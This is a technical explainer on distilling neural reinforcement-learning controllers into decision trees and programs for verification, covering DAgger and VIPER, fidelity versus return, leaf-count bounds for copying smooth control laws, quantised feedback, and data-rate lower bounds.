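# Where distilling neural controllers into decision trees and programs breaks down on complex control tasks

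## Distilling a neural controller into a tree or program, and how the result is judged

A controller reads the state of a system, such as a robot arm or a car, and chooses the next action. Reinforcement learning can train a neural network to do this by trial and error, but the network has no readable structure, and proving that it will never drop the arm's load or steer the car off the road is slow at best. Since at least 2018, researchers have trained a decision tree or short program to imitate a trained network, put the imitation in control of the system, and proved things about it. In this process, called distillation, the tree or program (the student) is trained on states labelled with the actions of the network (the teacher).

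Distillation works on small problems. On problems with many state variables, camera images or long episodes, the student often performs worse than its teacher, or has to be so large that the proof runs out of time or memory. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 students (trees, linear rules and small networks). The students almost always matched their teachers on textbook control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. The cause of this shortfall is much harder to establish.

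### The control problem, on cart-pole

Cart-pole, the standard small problem, illustrates most of the ideas. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. In *Cart Pole*, the version in the widely used Gymnasium library of test problems, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two actions, a push of fixed force in either direction. The reward is 1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

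The return is the total reward in an episode, so a perfect controller has a return of 500. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode or covered by a proof. A policy, also called a controller, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The controller and cart form a closed loop because each push changes the state in which the controller chooses the next push. The loop's reachable set is all the states it can enter from a given set of starting states, and a safety proof has to show that none of them is unsafe.

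The two main kinds of teacher are Q-networks and policy-gradient networks. For every state *s* and action *a*, a Q-network estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the return still to come if the teacher takes *a* and then carries on as usual. V(*s*) is the return still to come when the teacher picks the action itself. A policy-gradient network outputs a probability for each action instead of estimating returns. Some distillation methods need the estimates, so the kind of teacher limits the choice of method.

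### What the students look like

An axis-aligned decision tree compares one state variable with a constant at each branching point and has an action at each leaf. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, show one with four leaves that balances the cart-pole. It tests only which way the pole is turning and which way it leans. In every case it pushes towards the side on which the pole leans, so the turning direction seems irrelevant. Vos and Verwer describe the two halves of the tree as "almost equal", so any effect of the turning test presumably comes from small differences between the angle thresholds.

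The size of a tree is its number of leaves. Many papers count nodes instead, and a binary tree with *n* nodes has (*n* + 1)/2 leaves.

A programmatic policy is a controller in a small programming language with conditions, arithmetic and sometimes loops or memory. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for such programs by keeping close to a neural teacher. One that they found for cart-pole amounts to this:

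```
if (sum of recent cart positions) - (latest pole angular velocity) > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

The sum over past positions is a form of memory, which an ordinary tree over the current state lacks. The program is also very short, but it loses some of the teacher's performance. On the 200-step version, the teacher averaged 197.53, while the best result from the program search was 183.15, below the 195 at which the task counts as solved.

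### Why anyone would rather verify a tree

Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers the box of states that pass every test on the path to it, such as those with angular velocity below one threshold and angle above another. The whole tree is therefore a finite list of boxes with one action each, which solvers handle well.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, verify a decision-tree controller for a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The ball's motion and the tree are both piecewise linear, so the state space splits into regions *S*₁, …, *S*ₖ, and inside region *S*ᵢ the next state is a fixed linear function of the current one, $s_t = \beta_i^\top s_{t-1}$. They write down this constraint for every step up to a limit, then add that the ball starts in the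 upper half of the screen and that it never gets back there, which is the negation of what they want to prove. The result is a formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of numbers satisfies such a formula, then searches for a solution. If there is none, the controller never loses; otherwise, the solution describes a specific game that it loses.

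The solver found a game that the student loses. The student had played perfectly in test runs, but from some starts near the edge of the screen its paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The neural teacher did not have this flaw, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and the solver confirmed that no losing game remained. Distillation can therefore introduce faults that test runs miss. The proof covers only the student, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the student and accept whatever return it gets.

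Programs offer a similar advantage. Verma and colleagues proved bounds on the steering and acceleration commands of a program that drives a simulated race car, given assumptions about the sensor readings. They judged the neural teacher too large for the verifiers of the time. Proving that the car stays on the track is harder, because it requires analyzing the program and the car together in a closed loop.

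### Fitting a tree to the teacher

The usual way to fit the tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm from 1984. It starts with all the labelled states in one group, tries every variable and threshold, and keeps the cut that leaves the actions on each side least mixed. It then repeats this within each new group. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the recursion as stopping when all states in a leaf carry the same action, though in practice people usually also cap the depth or the number of leaves.

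CART is a greedy method that never goes back to revise an earlier cut. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses CART, although its stated aim is to find, among all trees up to a given depth, the one with the fewest disagreements on 100,000 labelled states. Finding that tree is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to the software behind many of these experiments, notes that greedy fitting cannot guarantee the best tree.

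A two-variable example shows the difference. Suppose the right action is "left" when *x* and *y* have the same sign and "right" when the signs differ. A tree with four leaves expresses this exactly. But with evenly spread data, a first cut at zero on either variable leaves both halves as mixed as before, so the greedy rule gives no credit to the cut the tree needs. That is a problem with the fitting, whereas the parity of *n* yes-or-no variables requires 2ⁿ leaves in any axis-aligned tree, however it is fitted. In practice the two-variable case is often harmless, because real samples are uneven and a few spare leaves help. On a task of this form, Vos and Verwer got a return of about 997 from CART-based distillation with at most 16 leaves, against 1,000 for trees that they optimised directly.

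CART needs labelled states, and it matters a great deal where the states come from. The obvious source is the teacher's own episodes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this goes wrong. A student that makes one mistake lands in a state that the teacher would never have entered, has no training data there, and makes further mistakes; in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon. Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects states from the student as well:

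1. Run the teacher, and record each state it visits together with the action it takes.
2. Fit a student to these pairs.
3. Run the student and record the states that it visits, including the ones it blunders into.
4. Look up what the teacher would do in each of those states, and add the new pairs to the old ones.
5. Fit a new student to everything collected so far, and return to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that does best on fresh data.

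In the general version, the teacher may share control with the student while collecting data, but Ross and colleagues found that the plain version above often works best. Verma and colleagues use much the same method for programs, and without it their search found no program that could finish a lap.

### VIPER: weighting the states that matter

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, so a small tree wastes leaves on states where the action hardly matters when it should use them on states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. In cart-pole, either push will do when the pole is upright and the cart is nearly still, but when the pole is falling and close to the 12-degree limit, the wrong push ends the episode and forfeits all later reward.

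VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, makes this adjustment. For each collected state it computes a weight,

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the teacher's value minus the value of the worst available action. It then draws a new training set from the pooled data, picking states with probability proportional to *w*(*s*), and runs ordinary CART on that. Everything else is DAgger, and Kohler and colleagues accordingly put both into one algorithm with a switch for the weights. On a version of Atari Pong, VIPER's trees came out roughly ten times smaller than DAgger's at the same return.

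VIPER's weight needs Q-values, which policy-gradient teachers do not provide. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the teacher's action probability instead, while Kohler and colleagues treat such teachers as incompatible with the weighting. Two papers that compare against VIPER may therefore be using slightly different versions of it.

The theory behind these procedures is weaker for trees than it looks. For the version of the method with a convex loss, Bastani and colleagues prove that after enough rounds some student $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

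$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1),$$

where *J* is the negative of the return, π* is the teacher, *T* is the horizon, and ε_N is the lowest average weighted loss that any single member of the student class could have achieved on the states collected over *N* rounds. The proof rests on the analysis of Ross and colleagues, who assume a strongly convex loss, one with a single valley that a learner can follow down. Tree fitting has no such valley, since a slight change to one threshold near the root can send a large block of states to different actions. Bastani and colleagues say this plainly and call their use of CART a heuristic.

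ε_N is a property of the class of permitted trees. If no tree of the permitted size fits the teacher well, ε_N is large, and the bound allows a large loss even where it holds. The theory also doesn't limit any further loss from CART missing the best tree in the class.

### Agreement with the teacher and return

A student is commonly judged by its fidelity and its return. Fidelity is the share of states on which student and teacher choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* computes it on 20,000 held-out pairs. For continuous actions, such as a force in newtons, the equivalent measure is the size of the difference between the two actions. Return is the total reward the student collects when it runs the system by itself. Fidelity is easier to measure but can be badly misleading.

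Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which a student's agreement with the teacher is almost no guide to the reward it earns. The states form a corridor numbered from −*k* to *k*, with the start at 0 and a horizon of *T* = 3(*k* + 1). Going down through a trapdoor one step before the left end earns *T*. Reaching the right end earns *T* − α, for some α between 0 and 1, and reaching the left end earns nothing. The teacher walks left and takes the trapdoor.

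Choosing between students by fidelity would pick the worse one here if one student always goes left and the other always goes right. With *k* = 99, the horizon is 300. The left-going student agrees with the teacher on 99 of its 100 moves, but its one error is to walk past the trapdoor, and its return is 0. The right-going student agrees with the teacher on only 1 move out of 100, and its return is just under 300, nearly the same as the teacher's.

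The loss that separates the students correctly is V(*s*) − Q(*s*, π(*s*)), the value lost by taking the student's action. VIPER's weight replaces that action with the worst one available. With two actions, as in cart-pole, this makes no difference, because the wrong action is the worst action, but with more actions it can. In the corridor, trying to go down where there is no trapdoor ends the episode with no reward, so every state from which the trapdoor is still in reach gets the same weight, *T*, and the left-going student again scores better on the weighted count of errors. The example is artificial, but it suggests that the weighting may not pick out critical states well in tasks with many actions, one of which is absurdly bad.

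A policy can also earn a perfect return without being stable (settling the system at its target). Bastani and colleagues trained a cart-pole student with a perfect return of 200 but could not prove it stable. Neither the student nor its neural teacher was stable, since the reward only required the pole to stay up. They obtained a provably stable student after switching to a teacher from classical control theory and to a tree whose leaves output linear functions of the state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports something similar for a cart-pole teacher that varies its force smoothly. Its tree has a fixed force at each leaf, so the force switches rapidly between levels and the pole swings between two bounds, whereas the teacher held it nearly still. The pole never falls, so whether the tree counts as a successful copy depends on what the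 user wanted to prove.

### Four places a loss can come from

If a student's return is clearly lower than its teacher's, the representation may be the cause. Even the best student of that class and size would then fall short of the teacher, and this shortfall is the representation gap. Other classes are available besides axis-aligned trees. Oblique trees test weighted sums of variables, trees with linear leaves output a linear function of the state, and soft trees replace yes-or-no tests with probabilities so that every leaf contributes to the output. A mixture of experts has several simple controllers and a gate that selects or weights them by state. If a richer class closes the gap in return between student and teacher while the data, teacher and fitting effort stay the same, representation was at least part of the problem.

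The failure might instead come from the training method, which covers the teacher, the choice of states, the weights and the fitting algorithm. A good student may exist that the procedure did not find. Bastani and colleagues start from a similar premise, taken from earlier work on compressing networks, that deep networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. One good student of the same class is enough to refute the explanation that the class cannot represent a good controller. Vos and Verwer's comparison includes an example, the grid-crossing task *Navigation3D*. VIPER's trees scored 0 there, but so did the teacher, and trees trained without a teacher under the same 16-leaf limit scored 49.3. Programs written in the same language can differ just as much. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) gives two short Python controllers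 for cart-pole, written by a system that generates and revises code. The first attempt averages 9.9 out of 500 and the revised one averages 500.

The choice of inputs may also matter. A test on the speed of a ball carries far more information than a test on a single pixel. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree a few positions and speeds extracted from the image, although the teacher took the image itself as input. The component that extracts such quantities is called a perception module, and a proof about the tree assumes that the module's output is correct.

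The failure may also come from the task itself, since some tasks may have no short controller in any language or under any training method. This explanation is the hardest of the four to establish because it covers controllers that nobody has written.

A student can match its teacher's return and still be too hard for a solver to verify, because the computation required depends on the number of leaves, the number of steps and the system's dynamics. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree with two leaves was safe for the first ten steps of a linear approximation. Adding leaves to recover return also makes the proof require more computation.

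An experiment can show that a factor caused a loss in performance only if it varied that factor. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports students far below their teachers on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated running robots, and suggests that the limit on leaves is "probably" the reason. But every tree in that comparison had the same limit of 1,024. The explanation is plausible, but the scores would look the same if CART had missed a good tree of that size. The cause is even harder to identify when several things change at once. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compress the screen of the game MsPacman to 16 learned features, pick out 36 states near the boundaries between actions, label them with the teacher and fit a tree to those. If such a tree plays worse than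 its teacher, the features, the 36 states or the tree itself could be responsible, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

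## Theory: how many leaves it takes to copy a smooth controller

A tree whose leaves each output one fixed action can only approximate a controller that varies its action smoothly. For simple control laws, a formula gives the lowest error that a tree of a given size can achieve. This formula doesn't depend on the data, the weights or the fitting algorithm, so it measures only the representation gap.

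### One state variable

Take a controller with a single state variable *x* between −1 and 1 and the action *u* = *kx*. The gain *k* is the change in action per unit change in state. A tree with constant leaves cuts the range into intervals and has one action on each, so its graph is a staircase laid over a sloping line. Over an interval of width *w* the teacher's action changes by *kw*. The best constant is the value halfway, which is wrong by *kw*/2 at both ends. With *N* equal leaves, each of width 2/*N*, the worst error is

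$$e = \frac{k}{N}.$$

Unequal leaves cannot improve on this, since at least one of them would be wider than 2/*N*. The largest action is *k*, so with one variable, keeping the error within 10% of that takes only 10 constant leaves, and keeping it within 1% takes 100.

### Several state variables

Now let the action be *u* = *k*₁*x*₁ + … + *k*_d*x*_d, with each variable between −1 and 1 and all gains positive. (For a negative gain, use its absolute value.) A leaf of an axis-aligned tree is a box with sides *w*₁, …, *w*_d. Between the box's lowest and highest corners the action changes by the sum of the *k*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, and the best constant is again off by half of that. A worst error of *e* therefore allows only boxes with

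$$k_1 w_1 + \dots + k_d w_d \le 2e.$$

To cover the state space with few leaves, each box should be as large as possible. Under this limit the volume is largest when all the terms in the sum are equal, which gives sides of $w_i = 2e/(d k_i)$. The whole state space has volume $2^d$, so the number of leaves satisfies

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2^d}{\prod_i 2e/(d k_i)} \;=\; \left(\frac{d}{e}\right)^{d} k_1 k_2 \cdots k_d.$$

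With equal gains, the largest action is *dk*. If the allowed error is 10% of that, *e* = *dk*/10 and the bound becomes 10^d leaves. Cutting every variable into ten equal slices achieves this bound. A tree therefore needs 10,000 leaves for a system with four variables, such as cart-pole with a continuous force, and 10¹⁷ for half-cheetah, a simulated runner with 17 variables. At one byte per leaf, the half-cheetah tree would fill 100 petabytes.

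Unequal gains make the problem easier. A variable that doesn't affect the action needs no cuts, so if only three of the 17 matter, the exponent is 3. A controller that is smooth but not linear is almost linear inside a small enough box, with the local slopes as its gains, so the same growth rate holds for small errors. The leaves are denser where the action changes quickly.

Half-cheetah also has six actions, one torque for each joint. If one tree outputs all six, every box has to be small enough for all of them. Suppose each torque depends on a different single variable. Six separate trees with ten leaves each, 60 in total, would then copy the controller with 10% error. A shared tree would have to cut all six variables into ten slices each, which takes a million leaves. Separate trees need less storage, but a closed-loop proof still has to cover every combination of leaves that can be active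 together, and there may be a million of those.

### Boxes and constants are expensive together

For the linear law above, a single leaf that outputs a linear function of the state copies the teacher exactly, whatever the number of variables. A tree with constant leaves can also be small if its tests can be oblique. The action depends only on the weighted sum of the variables, so a tree that tests this sum faces a one-dimensional problem, and 10 leaves give a 10% error with four variables or with 17. *Quantized stabilization of linear systems* (Fagnani and Zampieri, 2004) uses such parallel oblique cuts to bring a linear system from a cube of side Δ into a smaller cube of side ε. This takes about *a*Δ/ε regions, where *a* is the sum of the absolute gains, and the number of variables does not appear as an exponent.

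The 10^d count therefore comes from combining axis-aligned boxes with constant actions. Changing either one avoids that count, at least for a single linear action. If six torques depend on six different weighted sums, an oblique tree shared by all six may again need up to a million leaves.

A tree with linear leaves also needs many of them to copy a curved controller. Over a box of width *w*, a linear function's error is proportional to *w*², while a constant's is proportional to *w*. Reducing the error tenfold therefore multiplies the number of linear leaves by about 10^(d/2), compared with 10^d for constant leaves. For 17 variables, the factor for linear leaves is still roughly 300 million. Linear leaves greatly reduce the number needed, but they eliminate this growth only where the teacher is close to linear over large regions.

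### Sloped boundaries between discrete actions

Many tasks have only a few possible actions, like the two pushes in standard cart-pole. Constant leaves can represent these actions exactly, so the tree can err only by misplacing the boundaries between them. A boundary such as "push right if the angle is above 0.2" takes one axis-aligned test, but one that depends on the angle and angular velocity together takes a staircase of such tests.

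Suppose the state is a point (*x*, *y*) in the unit square, and the teacher pushes right when *y* is greater than *x*. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a horizontal distance *p*, there is a triangle of area *p*²/2 on each side of it inside the leaf. The leaf has one action, so it mislabels at least one of these triangles. The distances for all *N* leaves add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal, which gives a mislabelled area of at least

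$$N \cdot \frac{(1/N)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

A tree achieves this by cutting the square into *N*/2 vertical strips, then cutting each strip once at the height where the diagonal crosses the strip's middle. It needs 50 leaves for an error of 1%, while an oblique tree makes no error with two.

With *d* variables, the same construction cuts *d* − 1 of them into *n* slices each, then makes one cut in the last variable for every resulting column. The tree has $N = 2n^{d-1}$ leaves, and the mislabelled share of the volume is proportional to 1/*n*, so it falls about as $N^{-1/(d-1)}$. Halving the mislabelled share takes 8 times as many leaves with four variables and 65,536 times as many with 17. The exponent contains *d* − 1, rather than the *d* for continuous actions, because many leaves are needed only along the boundary; far from it, one large box can cover a whole region.

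*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curved boundary. The controller keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. A synthesis tool produces it as a table of about 300,000 lines listing the permitted actions for each state. Standard tree-fitting algorithms compress the table to 494 leaves. With tests derived from the kinematic equations, a tree of 6 leaves represents a controller that still permits every safe action and has the best performance. Discarding permitted actions reduces the tree to 2 leaves, but that tree only ever brakes down to the minimum speed. It is safe but hardly closes the gap to the car in front, so a small tree can satisfy a safety proof and still be a poor copy.

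### Why real trees can be much smaller

The bounds for continuous actions demand a small error at every state, including the corners of the state space. One might hope that an average would be more forgiving. It is, but less than one would expect. With equal gains and states spread evenly over the whole space, the root-mean-square action over a cube, measured from the cube's mean, is proportional to the cube's side. Cutting the state space into *N* equal cubes makes the sides shorter by a factor of $N^{1/d}$, so

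$$\frac{\text{typical error}}{\text{typical action}} = N^{-1/d},$$

where "typical" means root-mean-square. No other arrangement of *N* boxes does better. The table applies both formulas to four simulated systems, as if their teachers were linear with equal gains.

| System | State variables | Leaves for a worst error of 10% of the largest action | Typical error with 1,000 leaves, relative to the typical action |
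|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 10⁴ | 18% |
| Swimmer | 8 | 10⁸ | 42% |
| Hopper | 11 | 10¹¹ | 53% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 10¹⁷ | 67% |

Averaging over the whole state space is unrealistic because a working controller visits only a small part of it. A robot with a regular gait passes through nearly the same states on every stride, so its states stay close to a closed curve. If the student only has to be accurate along that curve, the number of leaves grows roughly in proportion to 1/*e*, regardless of the number of variables. Disturbances and the student's own errors push the state off the curve, so the number of leaves needed is somewhere between this and the bound for the full space, and the number of variables alone doesn't determine it.

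A tree can also earn a high return despite errors larger than the bound allows. Cichocki's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, used DAgger to fit trees with constant leaves to continuous teachers. On the inverted pendulum, 12 leaves were enough to match the teacher's return over 10,000 steps. Twelve leaves also came close to the teacher's return on Swimmer, a worm-like robot with eight state variables and two torques. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot with 11 variables and three torques, trees with fewer than 50 leaves stayed below a return of 1,000, and trees with about 1,000 leaves reached only around 3,000, compared with the teacher's 3,766.

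Cichocki suggests that Hopper may be harder because it has more variables or because an episode ends as soon as the robot falls. The number of variables alone does not determine difficulty, since Swimmer would then have been much harder than the pendulum. The pendulum's episodes also end when it falls, so that rule alone does not prevent a small tree from succeeding. However, Hopper differs from the other two tasks in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause. The bound is a poor predictor of how many leaves a tree needs to achieve a good return. On half-cheetah, the bound gives 10¹⁷, but Bastani and colleagues came within 5% of the teacher's return with 4,879 leaves.

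A small error in the action doesn't guarantee a good return either. Cichocki shows two trees from one training run on the pendulum, with similar structures and comparably low squared errors. One balanced the pole for all 10,000 steps, while the other, from a few rounds later, balanced it for 597. Like DAgger's count of disagreements, squared error gives no extra weight to critical states. How much an error lowers the return depends on how the system responds over the following steps.

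### What the steps do in closed loop

Control engineers have studied this question for decades as quantised feedback, in which the controller receives only the region the state is in, or has only a finite list of actions. A tree with constant leaves has both restrictions. Picasso and Bicchi's *Stabilization of LTI Systems with Quantized State–Quantized Input Static Feedback* treats the case where both the regions and the actions are fixed in advance. It starts from the known result that such systems can have only "practical" stability, meaning that the state reaches a small region around the target and stays there, but need not settle at the target.

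The simplest example has one state variable and the rule

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t, \qquad a > 1.$$

Without control, any deviation from the target at 0 grows by a factor of *a* at every step, as a pole tips faster the further it leans. The smooth controller *u* = −*ax* brings the state to 0 in one step. With *a* = 1.5, a tree whose leaves are 1 wide and use the correct action for their midpoints applies −0.75 between 0 and 1, and +0.75 between −1 and 0. Starting from 0.2, the state goes to −0.45, 0.08, −0.64, −0.21, 0.44, −0.09 and so on. It never gets further than 0.75 from the target, but it never settles. A start at exactly 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and −0.3 forever, but any nearby start drifts away from this cycle.

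Two states in the same leaf receive the same action, so the distance between them grows by a factor of *a* at the next step, just as it would with no controller. Narrower leaves shrink the band in which the state wanders, but states inside the leaf at the target still move apart. Delchamps (1990) proved in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback* that, for unstable discrete-time linear systems, no control strategy based on quantised measurements can make every trajectory converge to zero. If the system is not too unstable, suitable strategies can keep the state very close to zero for a long time. Delchamps also found that ordinary linear feedback of the quantised state makes the loop behave chaotically, and that treating quantisation as random measurement noise gives substantially wrong predictions.

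With other dynamics, the steps can produce a steady offset. Suppose *a* = 0.9, so that the system returns to its target by itself, and the leaf around the target outputs 0.01 instead of 0. The state then settles at 0.1, where the constant push cancels the return. A tiny error in the tree's action can therefore produce a much larger error in the state.

Distillation introduces rapid switching only when the teacher's action is continuous. In standard cart-pole, the teacher also has to switch back and forth. When the teacher varies its force smoothly, as in the physics-aware distillation experiment, only the tree switches rapidly.

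Bullo and Liberzon (2006), in *Quantized control via locational optimization*, bound the final wobble, meaning how far from the target the state can remain. They divide the state space into *N* regions, and the controller acts as if the state were at a fixed point in its region. For a linear system in continuous time, the bound is proportional to the largest gap between a state and its region's point. It holds only if the state starts inside a larger region around the target, because far outside the range of the partition the actions are too weak or wrong. Halving the guaranteed wobble means halving the width of the regions, which takes about 2^d times as many equal-sized regions for a *d*-dimensional state. Boxes are also a slightly wasteful shape, and Bullo and Liberzon's simulations in the plane favoured hexagons.

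### Spacing the leaves

Equal leaves are wasteful as well, because precision matters only near the target. Far away, it is enough if each action brings the state somewhat closer. In the one-variable example, an action of size *c* towards the target reduces the deviation |*x*| as long as

$$\frac{c}{a+1} < |x| < \frac{c}{a-1}.$$

One leaf can therefore cover everything between a given distance from the target and almost (*a* + 1)/(*a* − 1) times that distance, which is almost 5 times for *a* = 1.5. In that case, bringing every start between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 of the target and keeping it there takes 150 leaves of equal width, but only 9 if the leaves widen in proportion to their distance from the target (four on each side and one in the middle).

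Elia and Mitter (2001) proved in *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information* that this logarithmic spacing is the coarsest possible for any linear system with a single action, if a quadratic measure of the distance to the target must shrink at every step. The ratio between neighboring levels depends only on the system's unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which deviations grow without control. Fu and Xie (2005) point out in *The Sector Bound Approach to Quantized Feedback Control* that converging to the target would take infinitely many levels. With finitely many, the system ends up repeating a small loop of states, called a limit cycle.

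The saving in leaves costs time. Fagnani and Zampieri, in *A symbolic approach to performance analysis of quantized feedback systems*, compare three designs for the one-variable system as the target region shrinks relative to the starting region:

- With equal leaves, the number of leaves grows in proportion to the precision, and the state arrives in about one step.
- With logarithmic spacing, both the number of leaves and the average time grow with the logarithm of the precision.
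- A chaotic design needs only about *a* leaves outside the target region, but the state wanders until it happens to land in the target, and the average time grows in proportion to the precision.

Even this last design needs a minimum number of regions, which depends on how unstable the system is. For a noisy version of the same system, *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) gives the minimum as ⌊*a*⌋ + 1.

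Logarithmic spacing reduces the number of leaves a tree needs for high precision, but it helps much less with high dimension. Bullo and Liberzon describe it as having the same number of points near every sphere around the target. The number of spheres grows only with the logarithm of the precision, but the number of boxes needed to cover each one still grows exponentially with *d*. Ordinary tree fitting is also not designed to produce this spacing. Squared error gives a miss of 0.01 the same weight at the target as far from it, so the leaves become finer near the target only if enough training states lie there.

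The impossibility result does not hold in every setting. *Robust Finite-time Stabilization of Linear Systems with Limited State Quantization* (2024) proposes a design that brings a linear system to zero with finitely many regions, where the usual linear feedback would give only practical stability. In continuous time, two actions can be enough. If *x* changes at the rate *x* + *u*, then applying *u* = −1 above zero and *u* = +1 below it brings any state that starts within 1 of zero to zero in finite time. The controller then holds it there by switching infinitely fast, which is impossible for a controller that acts at fixed intervals.

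A linear leaf around the target avoids the wobble without any of this, because nearby states receive different actions and the controller can bring those states closer together. The rest of the tree can stay coarse. In their stability proof for cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues therefore analyse only the linear function in the leaf containing the upright position, and they suggest biasing the fit towards cuts further from that position to make this leaf as large as possible.

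## Lower bounds and examples: whether a task has a short controller at all

The leaf counts for smooth control laws apply to copies of one controller. The same task may have a different controller that earns as much reward and is far shorter, so a large copy doesn't prove that the task has no short controller. Proving that requires a lower bound that holds for every possible controller.

### Intrinsic complexity

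The intrinsic complexity of a task is the size of the smallest controller, in a stated language, that reaches a stated return:

$$C_L(r) = \min\{\text{size}(\pi) : \pi \in L,\ \text{return}(\pi) \ge r\}.$$

*L* is the language, such as axis-aligned trees with one fixed action per leaf, and *r* is the required return. Changing either can greatly change the answer.

A maze in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of *r*. A robot has to reach the exit, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The best policy needs 12.8 steps on average, and every axis-aligned tree for it has a path with at least four tests. If an average of 13.3 steps is acceptable, two tests per path are enough, so the tree has at most four leaves. This smaller tree keeps the robot away from a staircase-shaped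 corner, but chooses poor actions if the robot ends up there.

The language a controller is written in matters even more. Liberatore (2004) points out in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* that a policy that always takes the same action is tiny as a circuit but exponentially large as a table with one entry per state. Similarly, the parity function needs 2ⁿ leaves as an axis-aligned tree, but a program can compute it with a one-line loop. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Mansour and colleagues that a small oblique tree can always solve a maze with continuous positions optimally.

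A distilled student can also be large simply because its teacher learned a complicated solution, even when a much smaller controller would work. For a model with 1.5 million states, the tree-fitting tool dtControl turned a given policy into a tree with 237 leaves. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 23 leaves by letting the policy change, while losing less than 1% of the performance. In other experiments, they found optimal policies that fit into trees of depth 2, although the optimal policy from a standard solver did not fit into depth 5. Part of the reduction may come from their setup, in which the controller picks a random available action if a leaf names an unavailable one, so the tree doesn't have to keep track of availability.

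Any working controller gives an upper bound on a task's intrinsic complexity. Lower bounds are much harder to find. The best-known one in control theory comes from a simple argument about volume.

### How many actions an unstable system needs

Suppose a controller for the linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ chooses among *N* actions and keeps every trajectory that starts in a region of volume *V*₀ inside a bounded region of volume *V* forever.

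1. Over *T* steps, the controller can produce at most $N^T$ different sequences of actions.
2. Starts that lead to the same sequence receive the same pushes, which shift them all equally. If these starts fill a volume *v*, then after *T* steps they fill a volume $|\det A|^T v$.
3. This volume has to fit into *V*, so $v \le V/|\det A|^T$.
4. The groups of starts together fill *V*₀, so $N^T V/|\det A|^T \ge V_0$.

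Taking the *T*-th root gives $N \ge |\det A|\,(V_0/V)^{1/T}$. The last factor approaches 1 as *T* grows, so *N* must be at least $|\det A|$. Directions in which deviations shrink by themselves make the determinant smaller and weaken the bound. Applying the argument only to the directions that grow gives

$$N \;\ge\; \prod_{|\lambda_i| > 1} |\lambda_i|,$$

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *A*.

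The argument does not depend on how the controller picks its actions, so it holds for trees, networks and programs with memory. A tree with constant leaves needs at least one leaf per distinct action, so the bound also applies to its number of leaves.

Control theorists call this the data-rate theorem and usually state it in bits, with the sensor sending the controller log₂ *N* bits per step. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with the version for several variables and bounded noise, and Nair and Evans with a bound for a fixed number of symbols. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable eigenvalues. Adding stable variables therefore doesn't change it.

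For ordinary control problems this bound is very low. Take an inverted pendulum whose deviations grow at a rate of 4 per second, roughly that of a weight on a light 60-centimetre rod. If the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, the unstable eigenvalue is $e^{0.08} \approx 1.08$. The bound rules out a single action but not two. (The other eigenvalue is $e^{-0.08}$, so the full determinant is exactly 1 and would have given no information.)

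Two actions are enough for this linear model. The combination that grows is the angle plus a quarter of the angular velocity. A controller that always pushes in the direction opposite to this sum's sign keeps it bounded, as long as the pendulum starts close enough to upright for the push to overcome gravity. The other combination then stays bounded without further control. This controller is an oblique tree with two leaves, so if the aim is only to keep the pendulum up, the intrinsic complexity in that language is exactly two.

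The bound exceeds two actions only if the controller acts less than once every 0.17 seconds. Even for a system with 17 directions that all grow at this rate, the bound would require only four actions, since $e^{17 \times 0.08} \approx 3.9$. By contrast, copying a linear law in 17 variables to within 10% takes 10¹⁷ leaves. Instability alone therefore does not force a tree to be large at normal control rates. But the bound assumes only that the state stays in some bounded region, however large, and a user may want much more than that.

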